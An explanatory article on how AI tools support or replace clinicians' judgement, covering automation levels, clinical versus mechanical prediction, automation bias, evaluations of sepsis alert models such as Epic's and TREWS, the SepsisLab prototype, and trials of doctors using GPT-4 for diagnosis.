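# Decision support and decision replacement: how AI divides or assists a clinician's judgement

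## What it means to support a clinical decision or to replace it

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, flag patients who may be getting worse, take histories and suggest diagnoses. A clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional who treats patients) may weigh the output alongside other evidence, or the output may settle part of the patient's care without anyone reviewing that part. The people who design, buy and regulate these systems disagree about which parts of a medical decision, if any, they can safely leave to AI.

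### One patient and three designs

A 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department because he has been short of breath on the stairs for three days. The doctor first gathers information. The man's pulse is 104, both ankles are slightly swollen, and he has been taking ibuprofen for a bad knee. She then lists possible diagnoses: heart failure, a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), pneumonia and anaemia from a bleeding stomach. She chooses tests, perhaps a chest X-ray, a blood count, an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and a D-dimer (a blood test whose result rises when the body is breaking down a clot). She interprets the results, settles on a diagnosis and chooses a treatment.

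Management reasoning is deciding what to do for a patient, including which tests and treatment to choose, as distinct from diagnosing the disease. Two doctors can agree that a patient has heart failure and still disagree about whether he needs to stay in hospital overnight.

In practice the steps overlap. *Theory and Practice of Integrating Machine Learning and Conventional Statistics* (2022) gives a shorter list (gathering data, generating hypotheses, interpreting data, evaluating hypotheses) and adds that experienced clinicians may go by intuition instead of working through it deliberately. The doctor here probably had heart failure in mind before she asked about painkillers, and she asked because ibuprofen makes the body retain fluid. Her hypothesis led her to gather more data, although the list puts gathering data first. Any attempt to divide the decision between two steps has to account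 for this overlap.

AI could enter this case in at least three ways.

AI could assist the whole judgement. The doctor does everything described above, but with a system that has the full record. She asks it what else might explain the breathlessness, and it points out that ibuprofen can also make the stomach bleed and that nobody has looked at the blood count yet. This is decision support, in which AI gives information, options or criticism to a clinician who makes the decision.

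In division by step, the AI and the clinician handle different stages of the same case. The patient might answer the software's questions on a tablet in the waiting room, so that the doctor starts from a written summary. Or software might report on the patient's chest X-ray while the doctor does the rest. These designs often end with a sign-off, in which a clinician approves, corrects or rejects something the AI has prepared.

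Under division by case, AI decides some patients' cases and clinicians decide others. The hospital might let AI clear any chest X-ray that it scores as very probably normal and send the rest to a radiologist. Delegation criteria are the written rules that determine which cases AI decides, which a clinician decides and which they handle together. Whether this man's X-ray reaches a radiologist depends on these criteria, since a rule based only on the image may clear it, but one that also uses the words "breathless, ankles swollen" will not. The design may also include deferral, in which AI withholds its answer and passes the case to a clinician.

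Decision replacement can happen under either kind of division. AI's output takes effect as all or part of the decision, without a clinician judging that part afresh. If the doctor reads "lungs clear" and never opens the image, AI has replaced her reading of the X-ray, though she still makes the diagnosis.

### Why the labels mislead

*Who Is the Surgeon Now* (Yapıcı, 2026), a review of AI in orthopaedics, draws the line elsewhere, reserving "replacement" for a system that decides and acts with no human oversight. It equates the opposite, "augmentation", with having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the AI's output before it takes effect. There is good reason to set the bar so high, because surgery is a series of linked decisions and actions, and a program that beats surgeons at spotting fractures has not taken over their work. But on this definition hardly any medical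 AI replaces anything, and the unopened X-ray counts as augmentation. Whether AI supports or replaces the clinician has to be judged separately for each part of the decision.

The word "support" can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose that software puts "pulmonary embolism unlikely" at the top of the man's record before the doctor has met him. The manufacturer calls this support because she is free to disagree. But with eleven people waiting, she may never consider the question herself, and then the software has in effect replaced her judgement on that part of the decision. By contrast, a program that measures from an ultrasound scan how much blood the heart pumps with each beat may run with nobody checking it, but it still leaves her the whole judgement about what a low figure means for a man with a bad knee and a large supply of ibuprofen at home.

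Regulators have run into the same difficulty. US guidance of 2019 left some software outside device regulation on condition that it only "recommend" decisions and did not "drive" them. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* (2023) points out how easily that line blurs, so that clinicians may lean heavily on tools that never went through formal approval. European rules separate informing a decision from driving it by the manufacturer's stated purpose, whereas, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes, the influence AI has in practice is a matter of behaviour. A manufacturer states a purpose once, in advance. Whether the tool replaced anyone's judgement depends on what a particular doctor did with it during a particular shift. (Some critics go further and hold that most "support" tools do not support reasoning at all, a charge that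 comes up with sepsis alerts.)

### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers who study pilots and air traffic controllers had to describe how people and machines share decisions well before medicine did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits any task into four stages that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Automation can be high at one stage and low at the next. The paper rates the choosing stage on a ten-point scale. At point 1 the computer offers no help. At 4 it suggests one option, at 5 it carries that option out if the person approves, and at 6 it gives the person a limited time to object. At 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person. Keeping a human in the loop, in the sense given above, means automating no further than point 5.

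*How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021) applied the four stages to medicine. The reviewers examined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents for 49 devices approved by February 2020 that used machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). They classed each device by the most advanced stage it automated.

| Stage | What it could mean for the breathless man | Devices |
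| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Software sharpens a noisy scan | 4 |
| Analysing it | Software measures how well the heart pumps | 14 |
| Choosing | Software reports that a scan shows a clot | 29 |
| Acting | A machine adjusts itself or delivers treatment | 2 |

The stage alone is a poor guide to how much judgement a device takes away from the doctor. One of the two devices in the bottom row saves an ultrasound picture once the image is good enough, and the other steers an X-ray beam to reduce the radiation dose. Both act, but they take away little of the doctor's judgement. A program that reports "no fracture" is one row higher but may take away a great deal of it.

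So the reviewers added a second scheme, with three levels of autonomy based on how the device and clinician share the task. An assistive device looks for the same thing as the clinician, who has to confirm or reject what it finds. A device that provides autonomous information does a separate job, such as taking a measurement, and the clinician can rely on the result when deciding. A device that makes an autonomous decision supplies the answer to the clinical task, and either the clinician or the device can act on it. Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making*, the research group's own plain-language account, illustrates the levels with software that marks possible cancers on breast scans, an ECG machine that quantifies heart rhythm, and an eye-screening system whose positive results a general practitioner can act on without looking at the photograph.

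Of the 49 devices, 23 were assistive, 12 gave autonomous information and 14 gave autonomous decisions. In the table, however, 29 devices reached the choosing stage, so at least 15 produced an answer and still ranked below autonomous decisions, largely because of their instructions for use. One set of instructions included the warning that "patient management decisions should not be made solely on the results". Two reviewers rated every device independently. They agreed almost perfectly on the level of autonomy (0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), presumably because they could read it off the paperwork, and much less well on the stage (0.7). They acknowledged that actual use may differ from the manufacturer's intended use recorded in the paperwork.

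An assistive device also creates work that an autonomous one does not, because a clinician who must confirm every finding has to check the device's output, often by going over the same image. The reviewers suspected that a device that needs this double-checking may help less than one whose output she can act on directly. This is an argument for handing over a limited part of the work completely, provided the device does that part well.

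### Judging the whole or adding up the parts

Psychologists were already arguing in the 1950s about whether an expert should judge a whole case or a formula should add up its parts. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, posed the question in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Grove and Meehl (1996) later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person considers the data, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the conclusion from the data. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method almost always matched or beat the clinical one.

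In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the remaining studies the two were about equally accurate, and in such cases the formula is still preferable if it costs less.

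These studies compared ways of combining information, and did not show that a formula can gather it. Jack Sawyer had drawn this distinction in a 1966 review, and concluded that clinicians might contribute most by supplying judgements in a form that a formula could combine. He was proposing to divide the work by step, decades before AI was capable enough to share it.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman arrived at a gentler version, which keeps intuition but delays it until the end. As a young officer he redesigned the interviews with which the Israeli army assessed recruits. He told interviewers to score six traits one at a time, using factual questions for each, and to form an overall impression only after they had finished. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end and give a global score as well. By his account in *Thinking, Fast and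 Slow* (2011), that final intuition predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six scores, and both did far better than the old interviews. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave the general advice to assess the parts separately and independently before judging the whole. A hospital could follow this advice without AI, or use AI for some of the scoring.

The standing objection is that a patient's circumstances change what each part means. Suppose, in round numbers, that a D-dimer test catches 95% of clots and comes back negative in half of the people who have none. If the doctor put the chance of a clot at 10% beforehand, a negative result lowers it to about 1%, and she can reasonably stop looking. If she started at 50%, the same result leaves a chance of about 9%, which is far too high to send the patient home. Software that interpreted the test without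 knowing the doctor's initial estimate would give the same answer for both patients.

In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) warn that when AI carries out a chain of steps, one misread laboratory value can go unnoticed and lead to a wrong list of diagnoses, then to a harmful recommendation. They also argue that success in one combination of disease, setting and task is very little evidence of success in another. This is a reason not to reuse a screening clinic's delegation criteria in an emergency department.

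A defender of formulas can fairly reply that if the doctor's suspicion matters, it can be added to the formula. Medicine already does this. To decide whether to scan for a clot, many doctors use the Wells score, a checklist with points for each finding. This man gets 1.5 points for a pulse above 100, and 3 more if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely explanation. If his total is above 4, he goes straight to a scan. Otherwise he has a D-dimer test first. So whether he scores 1.5 or 4.5 depends on her judgement of the whole patient, which is one item on the checklist.

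A formula cannot include a fact that nobody foresaw. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. An equation predicts that he will go tonight, but it will be wrong if he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the equation. However, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts find too many such exceptions, and that when free to overrule a formula they have usually done worse than if they had simply followed it. The evidence for formulas is therefore strongest where people know in advance which facts matter and have already recorded them. It is less relevant to the breathless man if the fact that explains his illness comes out only because somebody thought to ask about his knee.

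### Trusting AI too much or too little

Even a well-chosen division of work can fail when a clinician has to decide how far to trust AI's output. Automation bias is accepting that output when it is wrong. FDA documents on OsteoDetect, software that marks wrist fractures on X-rays, describe how a doctor who sees no mark can look less carefully at the image and miss a break she would otherwise have found. She can also order an unnecessary procedure because the software marked something harmless. *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* cites research in which people prone to this bias looked for less information and gave less thought to what they had. A more accurate device makes fewer errors, but it also makes people more likely to accept those that remain.

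Automation neglect is giving too little weight to AI's output when it is right. Suppose that software correctly marks a small clot on the breathless man's scan, but the doctor settled on heart failure an hour ago and attributes the mark to a blurred image. The human in the loop has then removed the software's benefit. Designing against both automation bias and automation neglect is difficult because a measure that reduces one can increase the other. Stern reminders that the software makes mistakes, for example, may reduce automation bias but lead doctors to dismiss good advice.

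Checking an AI's work also takes skill, which clinicians maintain through practice. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's own ability at a task after AI has taken over or assisted with it. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes in reading X-rays needs those doctors to keep reading enough X-rays to maintain their skill.

### What a clinician could examine and change

The usual position is that clinicians remain responsible when they use AI. Macquarie University states that they are accountable for diagnoses and treatments whatever AI contributed, and Yapıcı likewise holds the surgeon ultimately accountable. This means patients always have a person to turn to, but it is fair to clinicians only if they could examine and change what went wrong.

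How much that covers depends on the design. If AI assisted the whole judgement, the doctor had the entire case in front of her and could reject any suggestion, so it is reasonable to ask why she did not. Suppose software took the history and never asked about painkillers. Every line of the summary she signed off was accurate, but to notice the gap she would have needed the transcript, the time to read it and a reason to be suspicious. A hospital that gave her none of these can hardly say that she checked the history. If AI cleared the man's X-ray under a sorting rule, no radiologist saw it. Only the people who wrote the delegation criteria, perhaps a year before he fell ill, could have changed that outcome.

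## Sepsis: helping doctors reason instead of giving them an answer

An X-ray is complete before anyone reads it, so a hospital can separate the reading from the rest of a patient's care fairly easily. Diagnosing sepsis is harder to separate. Sepsis, in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection, can kill within hours. A blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the patient's blood, takes at least eight hours, so doctors usually have to decide on treatment before they have the result.

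Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* that most "decision support" does not support anyone's reasoning, using sepsis, mainly in children, as their example. Their article is a proposal and reports no experiment, but hospitals have used sepsis alerts for years, and the record of those alerts partly tests the argument.

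### A diagnosis that rests partly on suspicion

Under the Phoenix Criteria, an international definition of sepsis in children, a child has sepsis if doctors have confirmed or suspect an infection and the child scores at least 2 on a scale of organ failure. The scale covers the lungs, circulation, blood clotting and nervous system. In practice, "suspect" means that a doctor has ordered a microbiological test. Sokol and colleagues criticize both parts of the definition. They say doctors order these tests too freely, which probably leads to overdiagnosis and needless antibiotics. They also argue that waiting for organs to fail is like diagnosing cancer only after it has spread.

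Software has the same problem, because developers need records labelled "sepsis" or "no sepsis" to train and test it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an adult as having sepsis only if organ failure appeared around the time clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A program that predicts sepsis by this definition is partly predicting what doctors will do. If everyone missed a case, it was labelled "no sepsis", and a correct alert for that patient would have counted as false.

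The other difficulty is that the sign of sepsis is a change in the patient's condition. Suppose two toddlers on the same ward have the same pulse, temperature and blood results at noon. One child's pulse has climbed from 100 to 130 since breakfast, while the other's has fallen to 130 from 170 the night before. Software that uses only the noon readings must give both children the same risk, even though the first may be about to need intensive care and the second may be ready to go home. Sokol and colleagues use such a pair, one declining and one recovering, to show what goes wrong when developers turn a continuous illness into separate predictions at fixed times.

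The example counts against one way of building models, which developers can avoid. Some models read the whole sequence of measurements, as Sokol and colleagues acknowledge, though they think developers use them too little.

### The case against ready-made answers

Their wider argument starts with what developers can measure. Good judgement about a child who might have sepsis is hard to define, but doctors' past decisions are easy to look up. So developers train software to imitate those decisions and then compare its accuracy with that of experts. The finished tool gives the doctor a conclusion to accept or reject, but she still has to reach her own. On this view, the tool's conclusion competes with her judgement and may stop her from thinking further.

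According to Sokol and colleagues, most diagnostic errors come from faulty judgement under pressure and uncertainty, and relatively few from a lack of knowledge. Two prominent causes are anchoring, which is sticking to a first impression despite later evidence against it, and premature closure, which is settling on an answer before considering all the necessary evidence. Both affect doctors at every level and appear to be more common among experts. A doctor who decides at nine o'clock that a feverish child has a virus may still, at noon, attribute the child's racing pulse to it. Software trained on her records can learn the same mistake, and a risk score that matches her diagnosis gives her another reason not to reconsider it.

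Sokol and colleagues would therefore have AI help with the reasoning itself. It could set out the possible courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each. It could help her imagine outcomes by projecting how the child might fare if a missing test came back high or low. It could also help her update her beliefs, starting from how common sepsis is among similar children and revising that figure as each finding arrives. They also propose cognitive forcing, in which prompts interrupt a quick judgement and make the doctor consider evidence against it, and suggest digital copies of individual clinicians that a colleague could consult for a second opinion.

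Grove and Meehl found that an equation usually combines facts at least as well as a clinician, which raises the question of why software should help clinicians combine facts instead of doing it for them. Sokol and colleagues answer by distinguishing three kinds of task. A structured task has a single best solution that someone could in principle find. A semi-structured task has several workable solutions, and ranking them takes both analysis and the decision maker's input. An unstructured task has no generally accepted solution, because the answer depends on individual preferences. They consider full automation suitable for structured tasks in a stable world, where the same signs keep the same meaning.

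Whether to start antibiotics for possible sepsis looks semi-structured. Treating at once protects a child who turns out to have a bacterial infection, but waiting spares other children a needless drug and slows the spread of resistant bacteria. Sokol and colleagues cite some estimates that more than 98% of newborns receive antibiotics unnecessarily or for too long. The choice of treatment may have no single right answer, but whether a child's organs will fail by tomorrow does, and a formula might well predict that better than a doctor.

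### Three modes, chosen activity by activity

Sokol and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to work alongside people:

- **Autonomy:** AI does a task without direct human input. Clinicians use the result as extra information, or it takes effect as a decision that they only monitor.
- **Assistance:** AI offers a clue, diagnosis or recommendation, which a person reviews and then accepts or rejects.
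- **Augmentation:** the task stays with the person, and AI helps her think it through, for example by showing possible choices and their consequences.

A sepsis alert is normally assistance. Both assistance and augmentation are decision support. The complaint is about support that consists of an answer.

Sokol and colleagues object to AI that hands doctors an answer, but they write that people should choose the most suitable mode for each activity rather than use augmentation everywhere. The activities they list match Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, from acquiring data to acting on a decision, so they also accept division by step. In a children's ward, monitors could record pulse and blood pressure unattended, and software could summarise the trend for a nurse to check. The doctor could then weigh up antibiotics with an aid that sets out her options, though her reasoning would still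 depend on measurements she did not take.

Doctors have long relied on laboratory results and MRI scans without understanding every detail of how the machines work, because manufacturers, regulators and trained staff answer for their reliability. The dispute is therefore over which parts of a clinician's judgement to hand over to AI, and whether anyone outside the ward can vouch for the results. A technician can check a blood analyser against a known sample, but no such sample exists for a sepsis score, because the definition of sepsis includes a doctor's suspicion of infection.

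### What the first alerts did

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The software calculated a risk score from each patient's record and raised an alert when the score passed a threshold. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that, in an independent validation, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the model in April 2020, a few weeks into its COVID-19 admissions, after nurses reported too many alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

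The model's dependence on doctors may explain some of this. Its inputs included antibiotics, so an alert could reach a doctor just after she had prescribed them. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it could use all the data, 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. It concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion rather than the patient's physiology. This is the best evidence that a model that imitates doctors gives them little information they don't already have.

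The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, had better results. Physician's Weekly reports that Roy Adams and colleagues monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The difference was 4.5 points among patients also flagged as high risk, according to Medical Xpress (2022), which also reports that several authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a health AI company.

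Adams and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to have an alert confirmed, although the commentary calls their study a trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, but those whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly may have had more obvious sepsis or a less busy nurse. Statistical adjustment can account for how ill patients were according to their records, but hardly for how busy the ward was.

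Research on TREWS also suggests that an alert can support a doctor without competing with them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. They described the system as a partner and a "second pair of eyes" that helped them decide whom to see next and reminded them of urgent steps in treatment. When they disagreed with an alert, they followed their own judgement. None fully understood how the model worked, and few thought that an explanation of a particular alert would change what they did.

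At the clinicians' request, the designers delayed TREWS's alert until the patient showed a sign of organ failure, so that a doctor could check at the bedside. The delay seems to run against the purpose of early warning. Even with it, clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Doctors seem willing to put up with a fair number of false alerts if they can check each one quickly.

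The interviews have their own limits, since some of the researchers had helped to build TREWS and one listed affiliation is Bayesian Health. A few clinicians worried that colleagues would follow the tool and stop assessing patients themselves.

### What the newer versions add

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had each tuned it.

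The researchers compared the two versions by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Version 2 still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (lactate rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). This makes the criticism that the software merely follows the doctor much weaker than it was for version 1, although the study could count only the cases that doctors eventually treated.

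The practical burden varied between the hospitals. The table uses, for each system, the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold score (0–100) | Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians when the model was right | Sepsis cases excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 14 | 35 | 7.1 hours | 30.1% |
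| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26 | 3.4 hours | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 22 | 1.4 hours | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 21 | 3.2 hours | 20.0% |

The last column needs some explanation. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up nearly a third of all cases at Michigan. The model had no reliable score for these patients when their doctors knew least about them.

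Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem of predictions at separate moments in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, where the untuned version 2 ran without showing clinicians its scores. The model reached 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one, when the researchers judged it in the usual way, by the highest score for each stay. Its result fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them.

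The usual method overstates the model's performance in two ways. For patients who develop sepsis, it counts only the eight hours before onset, which discards any earlier false alarms. Patients who never develop sepsis tend to go home sooner, so they have less time to trigger a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated the common remedy of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, and the figure dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered a false alarm early in their stay, which muted the alerts that would have mattered. Local tuning probably matters, since Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over a 12-hour period.

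Neither study can show whether version 2 saves lives, because Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to measure deaths and no clinician at Tufts saw the scores. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts and found that only three measured real-world outcomes. One was a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. That is a gain for people with sepsis, but the percentages exclude patients without it, who can also be given antibiotics because of a false alert.

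A broader analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), pooled 18 studies of mortality and found that the risk of death was about 19% lower where an alert system was in place. It found no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. So there is some evidence that alerts, the kind of tool that Sokol and colleagues criticise, help patients.

### SepsisLab: the same score with a next step

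Before these newer results appeared, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, asked five doctors and a nurse at one hospital why they ignored the Epic alert. They said it came too late. One emergency doctor estimated that anyone who relied on it would be three or four hours behind. Sometimes it fired just after a doctor had recorded sepsis and begun treatment, and hospital policy still required someone to respond. Most of the alerts seemed wrong to the clinicians, and they found the score hard to interpret. An explanation was available, but it was so deep in the menus that only one of the six knew about it.

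The clinicians also did not know how to act on a numerical score. One said that a score of 10% or 90% might not change the decision, but that a simple reminder to consider sepsis would be welcome. Others wanted help choosing tests. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the software targeted the wrong stage, giving a final answer when doctors needed help forming hypotheses and gathering data.

The SepsisLab prototype retains a risk score and adds a graph of how the patient's risk has changed and where it may go over the next four hours, with a shaded band for uncertainty. A list beside the graph ranks up to five missing laboratory tests. The doctor can click on a test to see how much the band would probably narrow if she had the result.

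The software draws the band by filling in each missing result with many plausible values, running the prediction on each and measuring the spread of the predictions, *U*. To rank a test such as lactate, it tries 500 possible lactate values, calculates the remaining spread for each and takes the average, *U*(lactate). The expected benefit of the test is *U* − *U*(lactate), and the test with the largest difference ranks first.

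A separate rule determines whether the software suggests tests at all. The software calculates Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, as −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of sepsis. With natural logarithms, this is about 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 0.20 when *p* is 5%. If the entropy is above a set level, the software recommends more tests.

On past intensive-care records, the model had an AUROC of 0.79 with every laboratory result hidden. When the software chose 9.6% of the results to reveal, the AUROC rose to 0.89, almost the 0.90 it reached with all of them.

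But a test that makes the model more certain may not help the doctor decide. Suppose she would give antibiotics at any risk above 30%, and a lactate result would narrow the estimate from "between 50% and 90%" to "about 70%". She would treat the patient either way. A test that moved the estimate from 32% to 25% would be more useful to her, even if it ranked lower, because it would change her decision. One doctor said of the prototype that if the model needed these tests, he would order them. He meant it as praise, but it sounds more like following an instruction than thinking through a diagnosis.

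The evaluation could not show which of these was happening. The same six clinicians who had criticised the Epic alert each spent about half an hour using the prototype on ten past cases, half of them with sepsis. They talked through what they saw and then answered questions. All six liked the test suggestions and the projected risk, and some said the design felt less like a rival. They also worried about the prototype's reliability, and one warned against showing too much at once. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the prototype led to better diagnoses, and no patient's treatment depended on it.

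### Which aids have helped patients

Alerts that prompt someone to look at a patient again are the simplest form of help discussed here and have the most evidence on patient outcomes, though much of it is observational. In the most favourable interviews, from TREWS, clinicians seemed to value the prompt because it left the diagnosis to them. The useful distinction may therefore be between alerts that a doctor can check at the bedside and alerts that only add to existing interruptions, which an emergency doctor in the SepsisLab study put at more than 20 an hour.

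Hospitals could easily use figures they already have to help doctors update their estimates of a patient's risk of sepsis. In the Michigan data, about 4% of patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 60% of those with it and 17% of those without. An alert therefore multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.5, which raised the probability from 4% to 13%. For a doctor who already put the probability at 30%, the same calculation would raise it to about 60%. A screen could show her this instead of only a score. However, the result would be too high if the model's alert was based on the same fever and fast pulse that had made her suspicious, because the calculation would count that evidence twice. A trial would be needed to find out whether doctors treat patients better with such a display.

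Software that projects what would happen if the doctor waited needs data on how similar patients fared without early antibiotics. In hospital records, the patients who went without them are mostly those doctors thought were less ill. A forecast that ignores this could make waiting look safer than it is.

For cognitive forcing, Sokol and colleagues cite research that it reduces overconfidence and improves reasoning, which is some way short of showing that fewer patients die. They also report that early studies of AI explanations found that these could lessen some biases and worsen others. (Trials of doctors who consult language models about a whole case are the nearest thing to a test of the wider idea.)

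One of their examples shows that studying clinicians' reasoning can be useful even without AI. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise babies with dangerous infections before the blood results came back, but could not explain how. Researchers went through individual cases with them and identified the signs the nurses had used, some of which were the opposite of those seen in adults. After checking the findings in other hospitals, the researchers turned them into a training programme.

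Sokol and colleagues also favour AI that only augments a doctor's reasoning because it leaves her responsible for the decision, as she is when she uses other medical devices. When an automated decision causes harm, they argue, it is unclear who is responsible. Holding the doctor responsible is fair when she chooses between options she can see, but less fair when the software left out an option or made a projection she could not check. Their own comparison with laboratory tests supports this limit, since other people are responsible for whether the machine works.

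Alerts remove the doctor even further from part of the decision. At the thresholds in the table, the model missed 40% of sepsis cases in every health system, and the doctors treating those patients received no alert to examine or reject. Because the hospital chose the threshold, it should have to explain that choice.

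## Language models as consultants on the whole case

A sepsis alert calculates one risk from measurements its designers chose in advance, whereas a large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to reply to whatever someone types. A doctor could give it the breathless man's full record, including his swollen ankles and ibuprofen, and ask what might be wrong with him, which test to do first and whether to stop any of his drugs. She could then question the reply. Unlike a fracture detector, a language model can assist the whole judgement because it can comment on diagnosis and treatment together.

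That breadth makes a language model's reliability harder to establish than that of a narrow tool such as a fracture detector, which developers can test on fractures. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, contrasts such tools with general-purpose language models, whose reliability may vary from one clinical setting to another. A language model also works only from what somebody has written down, and it may give a sensible-looking answer when the record omits a drug the patient takes, such as ibuprofen.

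### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran an early randomised trial of this kind of help, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. At the end of 2023 they recruited 50 US doctors, mostly in internal medicine, of whom 26 were fully trained and 24 were still in specialist training. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

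The cases described real patients and included the history, the examination and the first test results. The researchers took them from a set that was written for an older study of diagnostic software and never published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. They avoided very simple and extremely rare cases, and replaced telltale medical terms with plain descriptions such as "purple, red, lacy rash".

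For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Two scorers marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. The final diagnosis and next steps were worth only four points in total, and the other 15 were for a plausible list of diagnoses and the evidence for and against each.

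The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the six cases three times, and its median score was 92%. That was 16 percentage points higher than the score of doctors with conventional resources, although with so few runs the confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points. The doctors assigned to GPT-4 did use it, as all 22 surviving transcripts showed.

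There are several possible reasons why doctors with access to the model scored 76% when the model alone scored 92%. A researcher had refined the instructions for the solo runs over several attempts, whereas the doctors received no training, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used ChatGPT once or never. Some may have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed correct suggestions, which would be automation neglect. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have contributed, because empty boxes earned no points, and a doctor short of time might leave some empty while a language model would not.

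Goh and colleagues warned against interpreting the result as an argument for diagnosis without doctors. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in each case, so neither GPT-4 nor the doctors had to work out which information mattered.

A follow-up trial tested management reasoning. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* notes that there are fewer established ways to score this than diagnosis. In the trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open questions about five cases, with or without GPT-4. Experts agreed on the marking scheme through a formal consensus process.

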